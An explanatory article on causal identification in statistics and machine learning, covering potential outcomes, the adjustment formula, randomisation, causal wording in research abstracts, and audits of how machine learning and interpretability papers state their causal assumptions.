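# Causal claims in machine learning and whether the effects behind them are identified

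## Causal effects and what it takes to identify them

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with questions about the consequences of actions, such as whether a drug prevents deaths or whether a higher price will cut sales. It differs from prediction, which can use anything correlated with the outcome. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference with storks. European regions with more storks tend to have higher human birth rates, so stork counts can help a model predict birth rates, but importing storks would not raise birth rates.

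Many claims in machine learning papers and products are about cause and effect. A developer may claim that a training method makes a chatbot more honest, or a researcher may claim that one component of a neural network controls a behaviour. Supporting such a claim requires assumptions as well as data, and together they must leave only one possible value for the effect. Statisticians then call the effect *identified*. Whether an effect is identified does not depend on how well a model fits or how much data went into it.

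### Potential outcomes and the estimand

Much of the literature uses the notation of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to other studies in 1974 (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks*). A unit (a patient, a user, one run of a program) either gets a treatment, $A=1$, or does not get it, $A=0$. $Y(1)$ is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome it would have without. The causal effect on unit $i$ is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe that difference, because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each unit.

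Researchers therefore turn to the average causal effect over a population,

$$\text{ACE} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],$$

where $E$ stands for the average. An average can conceal a good deal. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, imagine twenty relatives of Zeus who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, and save six who would otherwise die.

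The average causal effect is one example of an *estimand*, the exact quantity researchers want to learn. Another is the average effect among those who got the treatment, which can have a different value. An *estimator* is a procedure that turns data into a number, called the *estimate*.

Identification comes after choosing the estimand and before choosing the estimator. Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*, set out this order of work for medical studies. Researchers first state the causal estimand, describe how the data came about, and ask whether the data and the assumptions identify the estimand. They then write down a matching formula in observable quantities, the *statistical estimand*, and choose an estimator for it. The *causal gap* is any difference between the true values of the causal and statistical estimands.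 The order matters because a better estimator gets closer to the statistical estimand but does not change the causal gap.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Its doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
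| Mild, treated | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All treated | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| All untreated | 500 | 130 | 26% |

The death rate is 10 points lower with treatment among both severe and mild cases, even though the last two rows make the treatment look harmful, with 34% of the treated dying against 26% of the untreated. If severity is the only relevant way in which treated and untreated patients differ, treating everyone would give a death rate of 25% and treating no one a rate of 35%, so the average causal effect is a reduction of 10 points.

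Without treatment, 44% of the 500 treated patients would have died, because 400 of them were severe cases. Treatment lowered that to 34%. Of the untreated patients, who were mostly mild cases, 26% died. The misleading 8-point gap is therefore the sum of a treatment effect of −10 points and a difference of +18 points in the death rates the two groups would have had without treatment. In a similar example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves mortality, but patients who take it die at 1.5 times the rate of those who do not, because doctors prescribe it to people with bad hearts. They warn that a physician who mistakes that association for an effect and withholds aspirin will be sued for malpractice.

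If the hospital's records lack the severity column, data on more patients will make the estimate more precise but leave its sign wrong. With 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the raw gap runs from about 2 to 14 points, and with a million in the same proportions it runs from 7.8 to 8.2. A more flexible model won't help either, because a neural network that sees only treatment and death can learn only the two death rates, 34% and 26%, which simple division already gives. Extra columns help only to the extent that they stand in for severity. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that without identification nobody can estimate a treatment effect without bias, even from infinite data.

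The reason is that very different worlds can produce the same records. Picture a second hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and where the treatment really does raise the death rate from 26% to 34%. Without the severity column its records match those of the first hospital, 170 deaths among 500 treated patients and 130 among 500 untreated. The effect is −10 points in one hospital and +8 in the other, and no calculation on the records can separate them. In fact, if one assumes nothing about how the doctors chose, the records only confine the effect to somewhere between −46 and +54 points. (The two extremes come from supposing that all the hidden outcomes went one way or all went the other.)

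Stith and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $P$ and $P'$ be any two full descriptions of the world, hidden potential outcomes included, that the assumptions permit. An estimand $g$ is identifiable if

$$P_{\text{obs}} = P'_{\text{obs}} \;\Rightarrow\; g(P) = g(P'),$$

that is, if worlds that agree on everything observable also agree on the estimand. Assumptions do their work by striking worlds off the list.

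### Four assumptions and the adjustment formula

Putting the severity column back makes the effect in the example identifiable only if four assumptions hold. In the table, $L$ stands for the measured variables, here severity.

| Assumption | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Among units alike on the measured variables, who got the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. | $Y(a) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid L$ |
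| Positivity | Every kind of unit in the target population had some chance of each treatment. | $P(A=a \mid L=l) > 0$ wherever $P(L=l) > 0$ |
| No interference | Treating one unit does not change another unit's outcome. | $Y_i(a_1,\dots,a_n) = Y_i(a_i)$ |
| Well-defined intervention | Any remaining variants of a treatment have the same effect, so a unit that got treatment $a$ shows its potential outcome under $a$. | $Y = Y(a)$ if $A = a$ |

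Exchangeability is also called *no unmeasured confounding* or *ignorability*, and positivity is also called *overlap*. The formula in the last row is the *consistency* assumption. Rubin combined no interference and a single version of treatment into the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), a term many papers still use.

All four can fail in ordinary ways. Doctors may choose treatments based on a patient's frailty, which no one recorded. A hospital may treat every severe case, leaving none untreated for comparison. One person's vaccination may protect the neighbours. "Losing weight" may mean exercise for one patient and illness for another.

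The adjustment formula follows from these assumptions in a few lines. No interference comes in before the first of them, because without it the symbol $Y(a)$ has no single meaning: a patient's outcome would depend on everybody else's treatment as well. After that,

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)] &= \sum_l E[Y(a)\mid L=l]\,P(L=l) && \text{(rule for averages)}\\
&= \sum_l E[Y(a)\mid A=a, L=l]\,P(L=l) && \text{(exchangeability, positivity)}\\
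&= \sum_l E[Y\mid A=a, L=l]\,P(L=l) && \text{(well-defined intervention)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line only splits the population by severity and averages the parts. In the middle line, exchangeability permits a swap: the severe patients who got the treatment stand in for all severe patients. Positivity guarantees that there are such patients, since otherwise the average on that line would be an average over nobody. The bottom line replaces a potential outcome with a recorded one, which is legitimate if the treatment on record is the treatment in the question. Everything left on the right is observable. Doing this for $a=1$ and $a=0$ and subtracting gives

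$$\text{ACE} = \sum_l \big(E[Y\mid A=1,L=l]-E[Y\mid A=0,L=l]\big)\,P(L=l).$$

For the hospital, the death rate under treatment is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, and without treatment it is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%. The raw comparison uses the same four death rates but weights them by the severity mix within each group, which is 80% severe among the treated and 20% severe among the untreated. Wang and colleagues note that the formula is much older than the theory around it, and that a version appeared as "direct standardization" in 1844.

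Inverse probability weighting gives the same 25% by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. Severe patients had an 80% chance of treatment, so each treated one counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, while each treated mild patient counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 160 deaths among treated severe patients and 10 among treated mild patients therefore become 160 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 250 deaths per 1,000. Other estimators, such as regression, matching and neural networks, can be used when $L$ has many columns. Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that the assumptions are necessary whichever estimator a researcher picks.

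Researchers can check positivity more directly than the other three assumptions, by counting the treated and untreated patients in the data at each level of severity. They can't check exchangeability this way, because they would need to know how the untreated patients would have fared with the treatment, and those outcomes do not exist. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, considers this same arrangement, in which a third variable affects both treatment and outcome, and concludes that its assumptions have no testable implications, which means they are compatible with any data.

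The other two assumptions depend on knowledge of the subject and on what was recorded. A table with one row per patient usually has no column for who infected whom or which surgeon operated. Hernán and Robins ask how anyone could know whether a treatment is defined precisely enough, and answer "We don't". Experts agree for the time being that a definition is precise enough, and may change their minds.

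### What randomisation secures

Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, define a randomised experiment as one where the researcher controls who gets the treatment and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the units, observed or unobserved. Assigning treatment by coin flip, for example, makes it independent of severity, frailty and income. Exchangeability and positivity therefore hold by design, without the researcher having to measure these variables, and the raw difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the average causal effect.

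A researcher may also randomize treatment with a probability that depends on severity, such as 80% for severe cases and 20% for mild ones. That experiment could produce exactly the table above, and the adjustment formula would again give −10 points. We would have more reason to believe this answer than the one from the hospital's records, because the design would guarantee exchangeability within each level of severity, and we would not have to assume it about how the doctors chose whom to treat.

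Randomisation makes the estimate right on average over many repetitions, but it does not make the two groups alike in any particular trial. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, object to the frequent claim that it equalises everything except the treatment. If ten patients are treated at random in a trial of ten severe and ten mild cases, there is about an 18% chance that one arm will receive at least seven of the severe cases. A split that uneven almost never happens with 1,000 patients, so the objection applies most to small trials.

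Even a randomized trial requires the assumptions of no interference and well-defined interventions. Random assignment cannot stop an infection from spreading between the arms, and a protocol that doesn't specify the surgeon may give different results when repeated. The trial's result also describes only the people in it. In an earlier version of their paper, Deaton and Cartwright point out that extending the result to any other group, even the population from which the sample came, needs separate justification.

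### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and the hospital supplies an example of each.

*Association* concerns which things occur together. In the records, 34% of the patients whom the doctors chose to treat died. This figure comes from the distribution $P(Y \mid A=1)$.

*Intervention* concerns what would happen under an action. For example, 25% of patients would die if the hospital treated everyone, given the four assumptions. Pearl writes the distribution of $Y(1)$ as $P(Y \mid do(A=1))$, where *do* marks a treatment that someone imposes.

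A *counterfactual* question is about how a case with a known outcome would have turned out under different conditions. For example, if a severely ill patient was treated and died, would she have lived without the treatment?

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, algorithms that try out actions and learn from the rewards, at the level of intervention. Answers at one level do not in general settle questions at a higher one. According to Pearl, no amount of passive observation yields an interventional answer by itself, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites a formal version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The adjustment formula can move from association to intervention only because it relies on assumptions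 from outside the data.

The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is harder to see. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. Saying heads has the same expected payoff as saying tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000.

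We know the mechanism for the coin but not for the patient who died, and even a perfect trial would not settle whether she would have survived without treatment. Among severe patients, 40% die with treatment and 50% without. Perhaps 40% die either way, 10% live only because of the treatment, and 50% live regardless. Then she would have died anyway. Or perhaps the treatment kills 40% of patients, who would otherwise have lived, and saves 50%, who would otherwise have died. Then she would have survived without it. Trials of any size would find the same two death rates in both populations.

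## What makes a statement a causal claim

A statement is causal if its truth depends on what would happen under some action, whether or not anyone takes that action. "The treatment raises the death rate" is causal because it is about what would happen if doctors gave the treatment to more people, while "treated patients died more often" only describes a hospital's records. Grammar is a poor guide to whether a claim is causal, since someone who writes "treatment predicts lower mortality" could mean that treatment lowers mortality or only that treated patients died less often.

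Machine learning makes this harder, because researchers can act on a model as well as on the world.

### Effects in the world and effects in the model

Suppose someone trains a small neural network on the hospital's records without the severity column. Its only input is whether a patient was treated (1) or untreated (0), and its output is a predicted risk of death. After training, it predicts a 34% risk for treated patients and 26% for untreated ones. We can now ask about three effects.

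| Target | What someone changes | What they record | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the world | Whether a patient gets the treatment | Whether the patient dies | −10 points on average |
| Effect of an input on the model's output | The treatment entry that the network receives | The predicted risk | +8 points |
| Effect of an internal state on the model's output | A value inside the network as it runs | The predicted risk | Depends on the network's internals |

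The +8 is a causal effect of the treatment entry on the network's output. To confirm this, we can run the network twice on the same record and change only that entry. This gives both potential outcomes for one unit, which nobody can observe for a patient. It is a mistake to report the +8 as the treatment's effect on patients.

Suppose the network copies its input into two internal values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes the risk in percent as $26 + 20h_1 - 12h_2$. Changing the input from 0 to 1 changes both values and raises the prediction by 8 points. Changing only $h_1$ from 0 to 1 raises it by 20 points, and changing only $h_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 12. Another network might compute $26 + 5h_1 + 3h_2$ instead. It makes the same predictions from the same inputs, but its internal effects are different, so inputs and outputs alone don't identify them. Even knowing every internal effect in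 both networks wouldn't be enough to tell whether the treatment saves lives.

A claim that a training method makes a chatbot more honest is about an effect in the world, even though it concerns a model. The action is training with or without the method, and the outcome is how the resulting chatbot behaves.

### Words that hide the target

Business software often lists the "drivers" of some outcome, such as customers leaving. Usually the list ranks inputs by how much the model's predictions depend on them. If calls to the support line rank first, a manager who takes "driver" to mean a cause might make the support line harder to reach. But customers call because something has gone wrong, and more of them might leave if nobody answers. "Impact" is also used in both senses. "The impact of age on the predicted risk" refers to an effect on a model's output, while "the impact of age on mortality",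 written under the same chart, is a claim about people.

A "counterfactual explanation" usually names a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. A bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan had her income been £5,000 higher. This describes the effect of one input on the model's output, with every other input held fixed. Actually earning £5,000 more might still not get her the loan, because she might have to change jobs to earn it, and a new job could make the model's decision less favourable. The explanation also doesn't establish that a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

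Statistical software prints "treatment effect" beside its estimate whether or not the assumptions hold. The word "causal" in "causal attention" has nothing to do with identifying effects. Attention is the operation a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text, and causal attention prevents each position from using anything that comes later. A "causal language model" is a language model with this restriction.

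### How scientists word their findings

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 articles, none of them randomised trials, published in 18 leading health journals between 2010 and 2019. For each article, two reviewers independently rated how strongly the sentence in the abstract linking the exposure (a diet, say) to the outcome implied that the exposure caused the outcome. A third reviewer saw both reviews and made the final judgement.

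| Causal implication | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Weak | 34.2% |
| Moderate | 33.2% |
| Strong | 18.7% |

Over half the abstracts implied causation moderately or strongly, although "cause" was the main linking word in only nine articles. The most common linking word was "associate", used in 45.7%. About a third of the abstracts (400) recommended some action. In 44.5% of these, the recommendation implied more causality than the finding did, and in 40.3% the two matched. Advice to eat less of something because it is "associated with" heart disease makes sense only if eating less of it would change the risk.

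The reviewers did not agree on what the cautious words mean. Of the 47 who rated individual words, 26 thought that "associate" carries at least some causal implication. Two reviewers of the same abstract gave it the same rating only 35.1% of the time, despite training and continuing discussion. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.29. A different panel might therefore well have produced different shares from those in the table. The disagreement also means that an author who writes "associated" can't count on readers to take it as non-causal.

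A larger study, by Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues (2026), used large language models to analyse 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles from 1980 to 2024. Cross-sectional studies measure people at a single point in time and can rarely support causal claims directly. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, an average of 46% of the articles had causal language in the title or abstract. The yearly share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60%. These figures measure wording, so they do not show how many articles had a good argument for their causal claim. Still, if cross-sectional data are as weak as the team suggests, better evidence is unlikely to explain the threefold rise.

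In an experiment by the same team, 1,105 readers often took abstracts with causal wording to provide causal evidence. They did so less when the abstract had a label describing the study's method (coefficient −0.4, 95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19) or used associational wording (−0.3, −0.43 to −0.07). The intervals overlap too much to tell which change had the larger effect.

The researchers also had five language models summarise 100 articles each, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*. The summaries could drop hedges or make causal claims where the article had reported only an association. Prompts to simplify the research or explain its practical implications often had this result. Prompts that urged caution reduced the problem, and with some prompts the summaries overstated causality less often than the articles'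 own abstracts.

Authors' use of causal language seems to depend on their habits as well as their evidence. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, classified the conclusions of over 80,000 medical abstracts and found more causal language from less experienced authors, smaller teams and male senior authors. They adjusted for study design and topic but did not measure how strong each study's evidence was, so differences in evidence could explain part of the pattern. Even their own paper, which is observational, refers to "estimated effects" of country, gender and team size in the heading of its main table.

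### Avoiding causal words or defending causal claims

Many medical journals restrict causal language. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles, reports that *JAMA* allows it only for randomised trials and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* bars it from observational studies. Of the 66 articles, 59 used the term "risk factor", and some discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

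The case for restriction is that it protects readers. The experiment by Isch and colleagues gives this some support, but another experiment gives it less. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Arizona State University asked people about Tylenol and autism, using the phrases "causes", "increases risk" and "a mere link". The researchers expected most agreement with "a mere link" and least with "causes", but people generally agreed with all three at similar rates. Only those with a college degree agreed less with "causes". Both results can hold, because the first experiment was about what people think a study shows and the second was about what they believe. Careful wording may change how readers judge an abstract without changing public belief much.

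The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, co-author of *Causal Inference: What If*, wants researchers to stop treating "causal" as a dirty word and to state their causal aim, because the aim determines the method. Researchers who want to estimate the effect of drinking wine on heart disease probably need to adjust for income, but they don't need to if they only want to describe how often wine drinkers and other people get the disease. If a paper doesn't state its aim, a reviewer can't judge whether its adjustments are right.

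In *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020) discuss a study that followed 1,000 children from birth to age 32 and reported that self-control "predicts" health, wealth and criminal offending. The researchers adjusted for intelligence and social class, and concluded that self-control was "a clear target for intervention policy". That conclusion relies on a causal claim, because a programme to raise self-control would help only if self-control affects those outcomes. Grosz and colleagues call the general pattern a motte-and-bailey strategy. Researchers benefit from the more interesting causal reading until someone challenges it, then say they only described a correlation, which an unmeasured confounder would not refute.

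There is some evidence that vague wording improves readers' opinion of a study. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, asked 142 people, mostly academic psychologists, to rate hypothetical non-experimental studies. Participants rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the description avoided explicit causal language, and thought the studies supported policy recommendations at least as well. But when asked how many of the two abstracts they had read used explicitly causal language, 79 of the 142 did not answer correctly, and 53 of those said that both did. This weakens the experiment, but it is consistent with what Haber's reviewers found about "associate".

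The rule is open to debate even within *JAMA*. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and the journal's editor-in-chief, Bibbins-Domingo (2024), still prefer randomised trials for causal questions but accept that well-conducted observational studies may allow causal interpretations when strong assumptions hold.

Hernán and Grosz have the better argument about aims, because a recommendation can depend on a causal inference even when the paper avoids causal language. But the inference also needs a defence, which is less common than the language. If the 60% figure is right, most recent cross-sectional abstracts in the social sciences already use causal language. Among the health articles that Haber's reviewers examined in full, 68.7% mentioned confounding but only 3.8% presented a formal causal model. Audits of machine learning papers look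 for the same kind of defence.

### Whether ordinary probability is enough

Pearl holds that causal questions need notation beyond ordinary probability, such as his *do*. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) disagree in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. They say researchers can answer any causal question by writing down a probability model that covers both the world they observed and the world in which someone acts.

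Their main example is aspirin. Let $Z$ be how severe a headache is at the start, $T$ the dose a person takes and $Y$ how long the headache lasts, with

$$T = Z^{a}\,\varepsilon_T, \qquad Y = \frac{Z^{b}}{T^{c}}\,\varepsilon_Y,$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. People with worse headaches take more aspirin ($a>0$) and have longer headaches ($b>0$), and $c$ measures how well aspirin works. With the values behind one of the paper's plots ($a=1.5$, $b=2.68$, $c=1$), people who chose twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average. Yet giving everyone twice the dose would halve the average headache.

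To get the second answer without *do*, they add a copy of each variable (severity $Z^*$, dose $T^*$ and duration $Y^*$) for a world where someone else sets the dose, so the dose no longer depends on severity. They assume that headaches start out equally severe in both worlds, and that duration depends on dose and severity in the same way. The average of $Y^*$ for any dose can then be calculated with ordinary probability. This amounts to using the adjustment formula, with headache severity in place of the patient's condition.

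Pearl's side reasonably replies that "everything" is easy to read too narrowly. A modeller who writes down the joint probability of every column in a dataset hasn't described the second world, in which a variable is set by intervention, and the *do* symbol is a reminder to describe it. The data can't supply that description either. A model in which dose affects duration and a model in which duration affects dose can fit records of those two variables equally well, but setting the dose will change how long a headache lasts only if dose affects duration. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that causal answers require significant assumptions. They seem right that the special notation is optional, and they regard the dispute as mostly about whether "statistical" means more than "associational".

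### Whether "cause" means mechanism

Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025) make a more hostile criticism in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*. They use ordinary language philosophy, which studies what a word means by looking at how people use it. They argue that scientists in different fields mean different things by "cause", but that the word consistently describes a mechanism by which one thing influences another. In physics, a set of equations can describe that mechanism completely. A causal claim in biology needs explanations that fit together across scales, from molecules to organisms, and one in social science needs consistent evidence from several disciplines.

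They mainly criticize causal learning, where an algorithm looks for patterns of statistical independence in data and draws a graph of what affects what. They point out that inferring causes from such patterns is itself an assumption. It usually requires the data to include every common cause of the measured variables, which is rarely the case. They also could not find one paper on real data in which the graph passed all of its own independence tests. They grant that the methods are useful but object to presenting the results as certified causes.

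That objection is sound, and it is strongest when an algorithm has to find the graph itself. It is weaker against a researcher who asks about one effect and states the assumptions behind it. A causal effect is defined as a difference in outcome between two actions, without reference to mechanisms, so a trial can establish the effect while the mechanism remains unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Knowing the mechanism helps more in judging whether the effect will be the same in other people, which a trial leaves open.

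## How often machine learning papers state and check their assumptions

Stating an assumption, checking it and being right about it are different things. A study of the hospital might state the exchangeability assumption, that severity is the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. It might then check how much its result depends on that assumption by calculating how strongly an unrecorded trait such as frailty would have to affect both treatment and death to overturn the result. Neither step establishes whether the assumption is true, because that depends on how the doctors actually chose whom to treat. An assumption can also be true in a paper that never mentions it, as when a report of a randomised experiment relies on exchangeability without stating it.

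Several teams have audited papers to see which assumptions authors state and check. Their counts measure reporting, not how often the assumptions hold.

### Intensive care

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that doctors can change during a patient's stay, such as fluids and sedatives. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the treatment policy with the best expected results, was used in 31 of the studies (39%). The other 48 used g-methods, a family of techniques from epidemiology that includes inverse probability weighting. Both approaches rely on the same causal assumptions.

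Two reviewers scored each study on three of them.

| Assumption | No mention | Mention only | Attempted check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | 25 (32%) | 34 (43%) | 20 (25%) |
| Positivity | 54 (68%) | 5 (6%) | 20 (25%) |
| Consistency | 70 (89%) | 9 (11%) | Not scored |

Only seven studies (9%) covered exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Smit and colleagues knew of no way to check consistency, so they gave the top score to any study that mentioned it. They did not score the assumption of no interference. They gave credit for any attempt to check an assumption, whatever its quality. Eight of the 20 checks of exchangeability were bias analyses, which calculate how much a hidden confounder of a given strength would change the result. Of the 20 studies that checked positivity, 11 never named it, so a search for the word would have missed them.

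The reinforcement learning studies left the assumptions out more often than the epidemiological ones. The reviewers counted inspecting the inverse probability weights as a check of positivity, because patients who were unlikely to get the treatment they received have very large weights. Of the 42 studies that used this weighting, 20 inspected the weights. Only 20 studies in the review checked positivity, so apparently none of the 31 reinforcement learning studies did. Those studies could have inspected similar weights, which compare the learned policy's choices with the doctors'. The check can matter a great deal, as in a reinforcement learning study of 3,855 sepsis patients by Gottesman and colleagues, where the effective sample size for the learned policy was only a few dozen.

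Thirteen of the 26 reinforcement learning studies with real patients evaluated their policy by the U-curve method, and nine of those used no other method. The U-curve method relates patients' outcomes to the distance between the treatment they received and the one the algorithm recommended. If deaths are lowest where treatment and recommendation agree, the policy looks good. But patients whose doctors departed from the recommendation may already have been sicker. Smit and colleagues advise against the method because it ignores confounding completely.

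The reinforcement learning studies did better in other respects. They had a median of 9,782 patients, against 1,498 for the epidemiological studies. All of them looked at policies that respond to the patient's condition, compared with only eight of the 48 epidemiological studies. Doctors usually want to know about policies of this kind.

The reviewers initially agreed on 86% of their 1,183 scores, which also covered study design, and settled the rest by discussion. Their search ended in March 2023 and covered one branch of medicine, so the percentages may not apply to machine learning in other areas or to more recent papers. They chose not to judge whether the assumptions were true, because that would have required expert knowledge of every treatment and outcome in the 79 studies.

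One of their comparisons gives evidence about whether an assumption was true. Seventeen studies reported one estimate adjusted only for patients' condition at the start, and another also adjusted for later changes in condition that earlier treatment had influenced. In three studies, the fuller adjustment reversed the direction of the estimated effect. If the fuller adjustment was right, exchangeability given only the starting condition was badly violated in those three.

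### Causal forests

A causal forest combines many decision trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between kinds of unit. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, examined 133 peer-reviewed papers that applied the method, mostly in economics and health. Of these, 54 used experimental data. In 72, the researchers relied on adjusting for measured variables, and therefore on exchangeability.

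Rehill found some test of positivity in 23 papers and some test of exchangeability in 18. Even if all of these papers were among the 72 that most needed the tests, only 32% of the 72 would have tested positivity and 25% exchangeability. Other researchers may have run tests without reporting them.

The tests of exchangeability were placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. One version, which replaces the real treatment with a randomly generated one, can't detect confounding. If we tossed a coin for each patient in the hospital's records, about 30% of both the "heads" and the "tails" patients would have died, because the tosses are unrelated to severity, whether or not anyone recorded it. The test would pass, yet the raw comparison of treated and untreated patients would still be wrong by 18 points. A more informative version looks for an effect on an outcome from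 before the treatment began. If the treated patients were already doing worse then, the treatment can't be the reason. Rehill does not report how many papers used each version.

Most of the tests also concerned the average effect, but researchers choose causal forests to study how effects differ between groups. Rehill argues that the assumptions should hold at the level where researchers interpret the results. A paper that reports separate effects for young and old patients needs exchangeability within each age group.

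Some papers switched to a weaker argument partway through. They estimated the average effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. To study how the effect varied, they then used a causal forest that relied on measured variables alone. Economists do not usually favour this, but Rehill suggests that many authors think powerful machine learning makes it more acceptable. Simulations show that causal forests handle measured confounders well, but this does not help with unmeasured ones.

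A more recent review of nursing research up to June 2026, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026), found 15 eligible studies, five of which used machine learning to estimate an effect. Studies qualified only if they specified an estimand and a way to identify it, so the review cannot show how often papers omit these. Even so, the reviewers judged that one of the five, a study of midwife-led care in Ethiopia by Moges and colleagues, had only partly set out its identifying assumptions. That study's estimates of the average effect ranged from 0.237 to 0.45 depending on the method.

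### Interpretability research

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. They can intervene on those parts directly. In activation patching, for example, they replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input and record how the output changes. They still need assumptions to infer from such results how the network works.

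In a position paper, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers from this field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. Three papers included a partial sensitivity analysis, and none tested a prediction that could have refuted its causal claim.

Lin and Liu also looked for papers that offered a validation metric as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. One such metric is the change in output after patching. A large change shows that the intervention had an effect, but that effect may have gone through a pathway the network does not normally use. Five of the ten papers offered a metric this way, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept metrics and identification separate, and both were critiques of the metrics. One person coded all the papers, which the team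 had picked deliberately, so the counts can't be used as rates for the field.

The team then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again they found no section on identification assumptions. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 19 papers counted as using a validation metric in place of such a section, and under a permissive rule 26 did. Lin and Liu treat the absence of these sections as their most robust result, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so finding none was nearly inevitable and adds almost nothing to the earlier finding of none in ten papers.

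The counts of 19 and 26 also depend on labels that coders often disagreed about. The coders gave the same label to 77% of papers on this point, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 again means chance agreement. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on 57%, with a kappa of 0.26. When another coder went through the 30 records, agreement with the strict labels was lower, at 0.25 for metrics and 0.08 for disclosure. Lin and Liu think the low agreement on disclosure shows that papers don't state assumptions in a recognisable form, but unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

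Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and classified both the method and the wording of each claim by Pearl's three levels of causation.

| Level | Examples of methods | Examples of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a classifier to read a property from a network's internal values (probing) | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
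| Intervention | Activation patching, removing a component | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Testing whether a component is necessary or a mechanism unique | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Suppose a classifier can tell with 92% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative from the values in one layer of a network. The claim "sentiment is decodable from this layer" matches that evidence. Under this scheme, the claim "the model encodes sentiment in this layer" is two levels above the evidence, because the network might never use the information.

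One claim was purely conceptual and got no score. The wording of 99 of the other 185 claims (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, by one level in 76 cases and by two in 23. Twelve of the 99 depended only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, and not counting them lowers the share to 47.0%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the wording.

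A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding with some human oversight. Checks of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16%, mostly to where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims again from a fixed prompt. Their rates of overstated wording ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell to 42%. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims. Krippendorff's alpha for the level of wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance as substantial agreement. This evidence supports an estimate of between a third and two-thirds better than an estimate of half.

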